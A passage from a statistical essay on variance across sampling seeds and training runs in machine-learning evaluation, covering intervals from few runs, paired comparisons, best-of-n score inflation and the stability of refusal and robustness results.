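Chang and colleagues' figures, for example, are 745 hours for pretraining, 30 for post-training and roughly 0.1 for one set of answers. With the standard deviations of 3, 2 and 1 from above, $b$ is 3.3 and $m$ is 8.7. So three post-trainings per base model and nine answers per prompt are about right, and any remaining hours should go into training more base models. Although post-training takes only about 1/25 as many hours as pretraining here, a fourth or fifth post-training of the same base model would be a poor use of those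 hours.

Most teams can't pretrain even two large models, but they can still measure $F$ and $S$, as long as they name the base model in the claim.

### Variation between sampled answers

The sampling seed is the level that takes the least compute to measure. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models 20 times on each of three mathematics tests, changing only this seed. Two of the tests are very small, with 30 problems in AIME'24 and 40 in AMC'23, so one more correct answer on AIME'24 raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

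Hochlehnert and colleagues describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, which is probably a slip. The largest in their main results table is 9.0, and the score on 30 independently answered problems cannot have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points. The 15 points seems more likely to be the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Even the smaller deviations make a single run unreliable. A 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so a single run could easily score anywhere between 20% and 38%. They recommend at least ten sampling seeds on tests this small, which reduces the error of that average to about 1.5 points.

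Repeated testing changed the conclusions about several published models. Other researchers used reinforcement learning to train Open-RS1 from the same distilled model, and reported gains for its model family were 10 to 15 points on several tests. When retested, Open-RS1 averaged 28.9% on AIME'24, practically the same as the distilled model. DeepScaleR, also derived from that model, reached 37.0%, a difference from the distilled model too large to be explained by sampling luck. However, each of these models comes from one training run. Averaging over ten sampling seeds reduces $S$ but not $P$ or $F$, so the results are better evidence for claims about the released models than for the conclusion by Hochlehnert and colleagues that reliable recipes for reinforcement learning are still lacking.

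Refusals also vary with the sampling seed. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every prompt with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable token). Another model labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label across their 20 answers. The next table gives the share of prompts whose label changed among the five answers at one temperature.

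| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

In theory, the first row should be zero. Larsen attributes the nonzero values to GPU rounding differences and to the labelling model, which was itself inconsistent in at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5. Flip rates also depend on how many answers a researcher collects per prompt. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, a set of five answers will include a disagreement about 23% of the time, and a set of 20 about 64% of the time. Flip rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both collected the same number of answers per prompt.

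For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and ten when mixing temperatures. That many answers are enough to find the most common label, but that label is a weaker guide to safety. If a model complies with a harmful prompt three times in ten, the most common label is still "refusal", yet an attacker can ask again, so the compliance rate is better to report.

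### Variation between pretraining runs

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each. Only the initialisation seed differed, and the data order stayed the same. They compared the spread of the ten scores with the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of test questions. For a model with accuracy $q$ on $N$ questions, that uncertainty has a standard error of

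$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}$$

and a 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side. Madaan and colleagues conclude that the spread between seeds is generally well below the interval. But they set one standard deviation against 1.96 standard errors, which makes the seeds look about half as important as they are. (Their term "seed variance" also denotes a standard deviation.) Dividing their intervals by 1.96 puts both on the same scale:

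| Benchmark | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| TriviaQA | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU | 0.57 | 0.37 |

On this scale, the seeds matter more than the questions for five of the 14 tests in the study, including the last three in the table. The figures are averages over training, and the models still scored close to chance on MMLU, so the ranking of the tests could change for stronger models.

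The two columns measure different things. All ten models answered the same test items, so the spread between seeds doesn't include variation from the choice of items. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points for one model that took five of its tasks three times at temperature 0. The paper similarly warns against treating those figures as confidence intervals.

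Improving the measurement can take less compute than adding runs. When models chose among the answer texts of MMLU instead of the letters A to D, the standard deviation between the ten final models fell from 0.49 to 0.12 points. Madaan and colleagues also favour continuous scores, such as the probability a model assigns to an answer, because the mean divided by the standard deviation is much higher for them. On ARC-Challenge, that ratio rises from 46 to 382. This comparison overstates the benefit, because a guessing model would get about 0.25 on either scale. With that baseline subtracted, the ratios are roughly 17 and 26, which is still a modest improvement.

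Models with similar average accuracy can still answer individual questions differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with seeds that changed both the initialisation and the make-up of the batches. Accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds, but Cohen's kappa for the individual multiple-choice answers settled at about 0.5. Kappa is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Summers and Dinneen's small image classifiers also had near-identical accuracy but made different mistakes. A researcher who cares about particular questions therefore has to measure the variation on those questions.

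Results from academic-scale pretraining can also vary much more between runs than HellaSwag scores suggest. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-weight models trained with eight seeds, even when only the initialisation changed. HellaSwag was one of the few stable benchmarks in that study too.

### Variation in reinforcement learning

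Most 2026 studies of reinforcement learning for language models repeat only the last stage of training, usually with three seeds. The spread between runs tends to be small on standard benchmarks. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) studied models that write code and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points for models with 32 billion weights and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for those with 7 billion.

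The starting point may matter as much as the size. *PRIOR* (2026) trained two differently fine-tuned versions of one vision-language model with the same reinforcement learning, using three seeds for each. One version averaged 69.58% with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and the other averaged 67.47% with a standard deviation of 1.08 points. With only three runs each, two equally stable recipes would by chance give standard deviations at least this far apart about 6% of the time.

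In other settings, the differences between runs are large enough to hide the effect under study. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward schemes by how strongly a model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. Under the reward for accuracy, three seeds gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, so a researcher with only one run could have reported a significant effect in either direction. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar problem in fine-tuning. Its earlier comparisons were based on the assumption that repeating a recipe would give the same score, but the variation between runs was about twice that from the usual sampling error.

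Sahu and Pandey split the variance further with a crossed design, training with each of eight seeds on each of three batches of data. On their hardest task, the standard deviation was 0.26 from the data batch, 0.12 from the seed and 0.22 from a remainder, which they attribute to nondeterminism between runs. They conclude that the seed is a minor factor, which holds for the effect a seed has consistently across batches. But a new run with a new seed is subject to both the seed effect and the remainder, so runs on the same data would still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Because each combination was run only once, the remainder may also include the effect of some seeds suiting one batch better than another. Averaging over runs is necessary in either case.

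### Intervals from a few runs

With $n$ independent runs, an average $\bar{x}$ and a standard deviation $s$ between runs, the usual 95% interval for the recipe's mean is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and accounts for the spread also being poorly estimated when there are only a few runs.

| Runs | Half-width of the interval | Plausible true standard deviation |
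|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 × $s$ | 0.4 to 32 × $s$ |
| 3 | 2.5 × $s$ | 0.5 to 6.3 × $s$ |
| 5 | 1.2 × $s$ | 0.6 to 2.9 × $s$ |
| 10 | 0.7 × $s$ | 0.7 to 1.8 × $s$ |
| 20 | 0.5 × $s$ | 0.8 to 1.5 × $s$ |

Both columns assume that scores follow a bell curve. In a nested design, $n$ is the number of base models. The three pair averages from the earlier example (71.5, 75.5 and 70) give a mean of 72.3 with an interval of ±7.1 points. Counting all six models as independent would give ±2.9.

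The third run reduces uncertainty much more than the twentieth. *CRAX* (2026), which tests classical reinforcement learning on simulated robots, trained 20 seeds in each of eight environments and found that the average interval shrank from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. At ten seeds it was still around 30% for the hardest environments, compared with 5% for the easiest. The paper traces the concern with seed counts to Agarwal and colleagues (2021), who wrote about classical reinforcement learning before language models made runs expensive to repeat.

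Three runs are enough when the effect is large compared with the spread. *RealGuard* (2026) trained a classifier for unsafe text with three seeds. At the smallest size, it beat an older classifier, GuardReasoner, by 1.21 points, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.62. But GuardReasoner's score came from one checkpoint and was treated as fixed. The interval therefore shows that the new recipe beats that checkpoint, which may have been a lucky or unlucky run of its own recipe.

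One run gives no interval for a recipe. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's record of post-training experiments, Verma (2026) withdrew a claim that a compressed 4-bit number format loses no quality, because it rested on one seed and failed when he applied his later standard for seeds. He still accepts one seed for some measurements on an existing system, such as how many tokens a fast draft model gets right before the main model has to correct it. Many prompts can estimate that average to within about 2 points because nobody retrains the system, but for the same reason they give no information about $P$ or $F$.

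Readers often cannot tell whether a "±" refers to the standard deviation or the standard error. The standard deviation $s$ measures how much single runs vary, and it stays about the same as more runs are added. The standard error $s/\sqrt{n}$ measures the uncertainty of the average over $n$ runs, so it shrinks as $n$ grows. Someone about to train one more model needs the standard deviation, while someone comparing two averages needs the standard error. The confusion persists because both are written the same way and the standard error gives shorter error bars. For a result of 70 ± 1 from 16 runs, single runs typically land within one point of 70 if the 1 is a standard deviation, but within four points if it is a standard error.

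### Comparing two methods

A straightforward way to compare methods is to train each one several times with unrelated seeds. *ReScraper* (2026) pretrained models with 400 million weights on two versions of web text, using five seeds for each version. The scores averaged 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations just under 0.004, and every run on the better text beat every run on the other. Five seeds were enough to show which text was better at that model size, but the paper did not repeat training for its larger models.

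To plan such a comparison, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the smallest difference worth finding. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n = 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that is 16 runs per method for a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain. Sahu and Pandey calculated that it would take about 46 runs of each to tell apart two of their tasks, whose success rates differed by 0.18 with a standard deviation near 0.3. They had far fewer, so they report the two tasks as one tier of difficulty. They also calculated how often one run per method would give a true gain of 7.7 points the wrong sign under variation this large, and got 33% to 44%. Their variation is far above that of most benchmarks, so the figure is a warning for agents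 that click through web pages and not an estimate for the field.

Pairing can reduce the bill. Both methods use the same seeds, and the researcher analyses the difference within each pair. If the two scores have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and a correlation $\rho$ across seeds, the variance of the difference is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared two reinforcement-learning methods this way on mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion weights, the new method scored 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points higher than the other on three shared seeds. Pairing the scores by seed gives an average gain of 2.2 ± 0.4 points. If the two methods had used unrelated seeds, the same scores would give an uncertainty of about ±1.2 points.

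Pairing helps only if a seed that is good for one method is also good for the other, and small changes in training can stop that from being true. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares Cue-GRPO with a standard method on seeds 7, 42 and 123. On the first attempt at each problem, Cue-GRPO's lead was −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points. The two methods' scores moved in opposite directions across these seeds, so pairing made the interval wider. The paper's main experiment used seed 42, the only one of the three on which Cue-GRPO scored higher on first attempts. The evidence is stronger for the paper's other claim, that Cue-GRPO solves more problems with 256 attempts at each. Its lead there was 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points, which gives an interval of roughly 0.8 to 6.0.

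Researchers who do not want to assume that the differences are normally distributed can use a permutation test. If the methods are equally good, the difference in each pair was as likely to be negative as positive, so the test goes through every combination of signs and counts how many give a total at least as extreme as the real one. Three pairs have eight combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains models with random rewards, uses this test with up to 32 seeds and states that its 200 test questions do not count as 200 independent seeds.

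Treating test questions as if they were separate training runs can easily produce a misleadingly small p-value. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) trained a vision-language model by two methods with two seeds each, and the new method scored 1.0 and 0.7 points higher. Pooling 21,342 answers gives $p = 0.00027$, but treating the two seeds as the data gives an interval of about −1.1 to 2.8 points, which includes zero. The small p-value is evidence that these particular trained models differ on such questions. The paper cautions that two seeds indicate variance without describing a distribution.

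Checkpoints saved during one run pose the same problem, since they share that run's random variation. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) therefore treats the run as the unit of analysis. Its statistical models either give each run its own random offset or compute error estimates that allow for correlation between checkpoints from the same run. *GSLM2* credits Bouthillier and colleagues (2021), among others, with showing that training variation can affect a comparison even when the test set's error bars are narrow.

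### When runs fall into two groups

All these formulas summarize runs with an average and a spread, which works badly when some runs succeed and others fail. On Sahu and Pandey's hardest task, about six of the ten runs had success rates around 0.80, and the rest were around 0.09. The average is near 0.5, which is far from both groups.

The evidence for two groups is suggestive. Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether a distribution has more than one peak, gave $p = 0.07$ on ten runs, which is not significant at the usual threshold. However, a statistical model with two clusters fitted clearly better than one with a single cluster. With five runs the dip test gave $p = 0.38$, so a team that stopped there would have seen only a large standard deviation.

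They report the interquartile mean instead of the average, following Agarwal and colleagues. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a few extreme runs have little effect. It doesn't help when the scores form two large clusters. Here it was 0.56, again between the clusters, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.81. If the low scores are safety failures, dropping the lowest quarter also removes the runs a reader most needs to know about.

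It is better to plot every run and give the counts, as in "3 of 10 runs scored below 0.10". If a failed run has a visible cause, the report can name it. In *PolyPythias*, two of the ten largest models were the only outliers by accuracy and the only models with sudden spikes in their training loss. A developer who watches for spikes could stop such a run early, but the two runs still belong in the count of how often the recipe fails.

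Finding a rare group of models usually takes many runs. Only 15 of Yang and Park's 278 models did well on the new task, and 216 did no better than their threshold for failure. Someone who trained just five of these models would have had about a three in four chance of getting none of the good ones, and would then probably have concluded that the recipe doesn't work.

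## Calculating how much picking the best run inflates a result

If a developer trains ten equally good models and reports the best score, that score will be above the recipe's average because chance makes some models score higher than others. The inflation depends on the number of runs and the spread of their scores. The more of that spread comes from real differences between the models, the more of the gain will remain on new data.

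### The best of n scores

Suppose the scores of $n$ runs are independent draws from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The best score is below some value only if all $n$ scores are, so if one run falls below it with probability $p$, the best does so with probability $p^n$. Averaging over all possible values gives

$$\text{expected best} = \mu + c(n)\,s, \qquad c(n) = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

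where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of $z$. For three runs, $c$ is 0.85. It rises to 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The first few extra runs therefore inflate the score most, and going from ten runs to a hundred adds only about one more standard deviation.

Real scores follow this formula quite closely. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) includes enough runs to check it: 10,000 short trainings of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, 500 longer ones, and 50 for each of three pretrained networks fine-tuned on ImageNet.

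| Training | Seeds | Mean ± standard deviation | Best, by the formula | Best, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short | 10,000 | 90.02 ± 0.23 | 90.91 | 90.83 |
| CIFAR-10, long | 500 | 90.70 ± 0.20 | 91.31 | 91.41 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50 | 75.48 ± 0.10 | 75.70 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised ResNet50 | 50 | 75.15 ± 0.08 | 75.33 | 75.35 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 50 | 76.83 ± 0.11 | 77.08 | 77.09 |

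The best seeds in Picard's study score about as high as a bell curve predicts for that many tries, although he describes the extreme seeds as black swans. His more worrying point is that researchers who tweak a model by trial and error draw new random numbers with each change, so they search through seeds without meaning to. Selection also happens across papers, because major computer-vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and reviewers favour high scores. The $n$ in the formula has to include every run that someone could have reported, and nobody knows that number for a whole field.

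### How much of the gain is real

In the earlier formula $y = \mu + m + e$, the score of a run consists of the recipe's average, the real advantage of this model, and the luck of the test items. If $m$ and $e$ are independent, their variances add up:

$$s^2 = s_m^2 + s_e^2$$

On average, each contributes to a high score's excess over $\mu$ in proportion to its variance, so the expected real advantage of the best run is

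$$c(n)\,s \times \frac{s_m^2}{s_m^2 + s_e^2}$$

Suppose a recipe produces models whose true accuracies average 80%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The developer scores each run on a separate set of 1,000 questions, which adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/1000}$, or 1.26 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.36 + 1.60} = 1.4$ points, and only 18% of their variance comes from real differences between the models.

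| Runs | Expected best score | Expected true accuracy of that run | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2% | 80.2% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 81.6% | 80.3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 82.2% | 80.4% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 83.5% | 80.6% | 2.9 |

The best of ten runs appears to be 2.2 points better than average but is only 0.4 points better. Picking the best of 100 runs instead would raise the reported score by another 1.4 points and the chosen run's true accuracy by 0.2.

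Adding questions would help more than adding runs. With 10,000 questions per run, the noise falls to 0.4 points, and the best of ten runs scores about 81.1%, with a true score of about 80.8%. The reported score is lower than before, but the chosen model is better because noise has less influence on which run scores highest. The chosen model is also better than the one picked from a hundred runs with 1,000 questions each.

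### When all runs answer the same questions

Developers usually give every run the same test. If the test happens to be easy, all ten scores go up together, which makes the published score too high but doesn't affect which run scores highest. The inflation from picking the best run comes from luck that differs between runs, where one happens to get borderline questions right that another gets wrong.

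Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, works out how large this part is. He assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group: of the pictures that 70% of the runs label as cats, 70% really are cats. For a task with two classes, an average error rate $\text{err}$ and $N$ test items, the noise between runs then has a variance of about

$$s_e^2 \approx \frac{\text{err}}{2N}$$

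He tested this on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and it predicted the measured spread almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). In the worked example, the noise between runs falls from 1.26 points to 1.0. The best of ten runs would then score about 81.8%, but its true score would be about 80.5%. The shared part, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, moves all the scores up or down together, so comparing the ten runs cannot reveal it.

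With $k$ classes, where $k$ is more than two, Jordan proves only that the variance of the scores is on average at least $\text{err}/(kN)$. A developer can still estimate the real spread from the answers themselves. Let $v$ be the variance between the runs' error rates and $\varepsilon_i$ the share of runs that get item $i$ wrong. Jordan's estimate is

$$\hat{s}_m^2 = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(v - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

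The sum gives the variance the scores would have if each run's mistakes were independent coin flips, with the odds set by how hard each item is. Any variance beyond that means that some runs are better across many items at once. (With only ten runs, the sum comes out about 10% too low, so it should be multiplied by 10/9.)

Jordan trained 60,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with one recipe. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 expected if each network's mistakes on different images were independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If those results were independent, 21.97% would have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did. Jordan estimates that the networks' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on new images from the same distribution, had a standard deviation of 0.033 points,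 which accounts for only about 5% of the variance in test accuracy. The best of ten such runs would be expected to score 0.23 points above average on the test set, but its true accuracy would be only about 0.01 points above average.

The real share can be much larger when training stops early. After only 4 of the 64 passes through the data, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, and the real standard deviation was 0.52. The real spread can also change a lot when the total spread changes little. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the standard deviation on the test rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated real variance rose fivefold.

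### Correcting the reported score

Scoring the chosen run once on a confirmation set removes the inflation. In the worked example, the new score will be 80.4% on average. But with 1,000 questions its standard error is still 1.26 points, so it will fall below 80%, the average of all the runs, nearly four times in ten. A developer should expect this and not take it as a reason to try the runner-up.

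If no new data are available, the developer can shrink the score toward the average of the runs, $\bar{y}$:

$$\text{corrected score} = \bar{y} + \frac{s_m^2}{s_m^2 + s_e^2}\,(y - \bar{y})$$

Here that gives $80 + 0.18 \times 2.2$, or 80.4%, with a standard error of about 0.54 points. This seems better than the confirmation set, but it assumes that the developer knows the real share. With ten runs, chance alone could put the estimated share anywhere between 0 and 0.61. About four times in ten, the scores would spread no more than expected from noise, and the correction would wrongly cancel the whole gain. Shrinkage is therefore most useful when the developer already knows the real spread from many earlier runs of similar recipes. It also cannot correct for an easy test that raised all the scores.

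Both methods estimate how good the chosen model is. Someone who wants to copy the search needs to know what the best of $n$ new runs would score, and Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed publishing this as a curve. They sort the $B$ scores a team already has from lowest to highest, $v_1$ to $v_B$, and estimate the expected best of $n$ as

$$\sum_{j=1}^{B} v_j\left[\left(\frac{j}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{j-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

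The calculation needs no extra training. It applies to any random search, whether over seeds or other settings, and it can change which method looks better. In one example, a simple logistic regression classified film reviews better than a neural network if the researcher tried fewer than about ten settings, but the network did better when the researcher tried more.

The formula gives results that are slightly too low, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved. It treats the $n$ runs as draws with replacement, so the same run can come up twice. Their version averages the best score over all sets of $n$ different runs:

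$$\sum_{j=n}^{B} v_j\,\binom{j-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{B}{n}$$

For five runs that scored 78, 79, 80, 81 and 83, the expected best of three is 81.7 by the original formula and 82.1 by the corrected one. This difference can change which model ranks first. In a simulation with 25 trials, the average curve from the original formula ranked the weaker of two document classifiers first at the largest budgets.

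Error bars for these curves are harder to get right, because the best score depends on the few runs at the top. Tang and colleagues found that 95% bootstrap intervals for the best of 20, computed from 50 trials, contained the true value only about 70% of the time. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) solved this with confidence bands that hold for the whole curve at once and don't assume normally distributed scores. They also showed that with too few runs, curves without bands can contradict each other without any warning to the reader.

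Even a correct curve is inflated, because it shows the best score on the *selection set*. In the worked example, the curve would climb to 83.5% at a hundred runs, while the chosen models only reached 80.6%. A team that wants to show how much the extra runs help should also plot the chosen runs' scores on a confirmation set.

### Best seeds on 2,047 datasets

The largest measurement of this inflation is in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), which compared correct and flawed ways of scoring models on 2,047 public datasets, all tables with two classes to predict. Roth scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. For 1,965 of the datasets, Roth trained random forests (which combine many randomly grown decision trees) with up to 100 seeds and compared the best score with the average.

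The measured gains match the best-of-$n$ formula to the third decimal place, with a single standard deviation of 0.0105 AUC for all five rows:

| Seeds tried | Measured gain in AUC | $c(n) \times 0.0105$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Logistic regression gained nothing at any number of seeds, because its training reaches the same solution every time.

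The size of the typical gain is less certain. A separate experiment in the same paper gives 0.045 for the best of ten, nearly three times as much. But a test of the background noise found that random-forest scores on the median dataset had a standard deviation of only 0.0027 between seeds, which implies a gain of about 0.004. A minority of datasets with very noisy scores probably raises the averages considerably.

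The gain shrinks as datasets grow. Using smaller and larger samples of the same data, Roth found a best-of-ten gain of 0.137 with 50 rows, 0.056 with 1,000, 0.059 with 2,000, 0.007 with 5,000 and 0.005 with 10,000. He concludes that seed inflation vanishes by 5,000 rows, but the sudden drop may come from a change in which datasets were measured. The figures up to 2,000 rows come from 239 datasets, while those for larger samples come only from the 152 that have at least 10,000 rows, which may be less noisy. If the gain came from which items happened to be in the test set, it should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, by about 37% between 2,000 and 5,000 rows, but it fell by 88%. A developer with 5,000 examples therefore shouldn't assume that picking the best seed is harmless.

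Roth also measured the gain from picking the best of ten configurations by test score. At 10,000 rows, this gain was still 0.039, compared with 0.005 for picking the best seed. He attributes the difference to some algorithms really being better than others, whereas he assumes that seeds differ only by luck. He acknowledges that he did not test this assumption, although he could have done so using the individual forests' predictions.

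### How often a picked result passes a test

Picking the best runs also inflates comparisons between methods. In the simulation described earlier, Bao and Bindschaedler compared the best three of ten runs with three random ones. If scores are normally distributed, the top three of ten average 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, so selection alone gives the "proposed method" an advantage of that size. They repeated the simulation at four levels of differential privacy, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise in training.

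| Privacy | Standard deviation between runs (points) | False wins, comparing averages ± standard deviation | False wins, paired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 34.5% | 14.1% |
| $\varepsilon = 8$ | 0.05 | 35.7% | 15.3% |
| $\varepsilon = 4$ | 0.07 | 38.2% | 17.4% |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.09 | 39.7% | 18.6% |
| $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 0.23 | 40.2% | 19.1% |

Honest researchers would get a false win from the t-test about 2.5% of the time. Bao and Bindschaedler use 5% as their comparison, but their test is two-sided, so half of those chance results would favour the baseline. Measured against 2.5%, picking makes a false win about six to eight times as likely. The looser rule would give honest researchers a false win at most about 7% of the time if scores follow a bell curve, so most of its failures here also come from picking.

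They take the rising rates as a sign that privacy noise gives more room for seed hacking. The size of the false gain does grow, from about 0.02 points to 0.25, but the rates, which depend on the gap relative to the spread, rise only slightly. This small rise may be due to the shape of the distribution. Without privacy noise, the average run scored 98.32% and the best of 500 scored only 98.33%, so picking the best run gained almost nothing.

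### Does a good seed stay good?

The argument that some seeds are good in themselves goes back to Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned the large version of BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks, changing only the initial weights of the last layer and the data order. The best runs did far better than published results for the same model. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the best score was 77.3%, up from about 70% in earlier results.

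These scores come from the same validation data used to pick the runs, and RTE has only 277 validation examples. With an error rate around 30%, Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. The best of 625 equally good models would then score about 7 points above their average, so luck alone could explain a gain of this size.

They also tested whether the best and worst seeds for each task differed, and all eight comparisons were significant at the 5% level. However, picking the extremes inflates the significance here too. If 25 initialisations were all equally good, the best and worst would still typically differ at $p \approx 0.01$. Five of the eight p-values lie between 0.003 and 0.033, about what picking alone would produce. The other three, for the initialisations on two tasks and the data order on a third, are below 0.0003 and harder to explain by picking alone.

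Their most surprising result is that initialisation 12 came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. If ranks on different tasks were unrelated, the chance of some initialisation making the top three on all four would be about 0.5%. This is decent evidence that one initialisation of that last layer can suit several tasks, although the researchers noticed the pattern only after looking at the results. The finding covers one small layer on top of one pretrained network, so it gives no reason to expect 12 to be a good seed for anything else.

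Picard found that the spread of accuracy on CIFAR-10 stopped shrinking once training had converged, and concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better. This doesn't follow, because he scored all the runs on the same set of images, and luck on those images would also produce a stable spread.

Jordan tested this by splitting the CIFAR-10 test pictures into two halves. The fully trained networks that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and the single best network on the first half was not even above average on the second. He also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task that Dodge and colleagues had used. For the smaller model, the real standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points, compared with a total of 0.80, and the best 15% of seeds on the validation data gained 0.09 points on the test data. For the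 larger model, the real standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with a total of 2.24, so almost all of the best seeds' advantage was real.

This partly vindicates Dodge and colleagues, who used the larger BERT. On three of their four tasks, some runs failed and did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Picking a good run is worthwhile on those tasks, but much of the benefit probably comes from avoiding failed runs, which takes a few runs rather than hundreds. A run's success also doesn't show that its seed number is good in itself. In Yang and Park's toy pretraining, a successful run's initial weights did no better than others once they were combined with new data orders.

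Runs that are equally good on ordinary test data can still differ on unusual data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated a real standard deviation between runs of 0.034 points on the standard test pictures but 0.257 on a set of sketches of the same kinds of objects. A developer who expects unusual inputs may therefore gain something by picking a run, if the selection set contains such inputs.

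Robustness to tampering can vary even more between seeds. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. For each of 100 pictures, a program then tried to prove that changing the pixels by less than a set amount each could not alter the network's answer. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but at one size of change, the share of pictures with a proof averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Sampling only 100 pictures would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. The networks' results on the first 50 pictures also had a correlation of at least 0.966 with their results on the other 50, as expected if the differences between networks are real.

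The lowest correlation was 0.311, on photographs of the surface of Mars that the networks had to sort by whether they showed frost. Le and Cao conclude that choosing the most robust seed is unsound because its advantage may not last. Their digit results are evidence against this, and the Mars results are too few to settle the question, because with ten networks a measured correlation of 0.311 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The spread on the Mars pictures was also mostly 5 to 6 points, close to what chance could produce with 100 pictures, so the halves might agree much better if each contained a few thousand.

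## Checking whether safety behaviour repeats between runs

Le and Cao's digit readers were almost equally accurate but differed widely in how well they resisted tampering. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) had found a similar gap in language models years earlier. Their copies of BERT had similar test scores but generalised very differently to new kinds of input. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) called the problem underspecification, meaning that many different models can pass the same test equally well and chance decides which of them a training run produces. They also found that a new pretraining seed changed how biased a model appeared to be, as did Sellam and colleagues (2022) with MultiBERTs, a suite of repeated BERT pretrainings.

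None of these studies included a model trained to refuse harmful requests. A developer who retrains such a model from scratch will want to know whether the new one refuses about as often as the old one and whether it fails on the same prompts.

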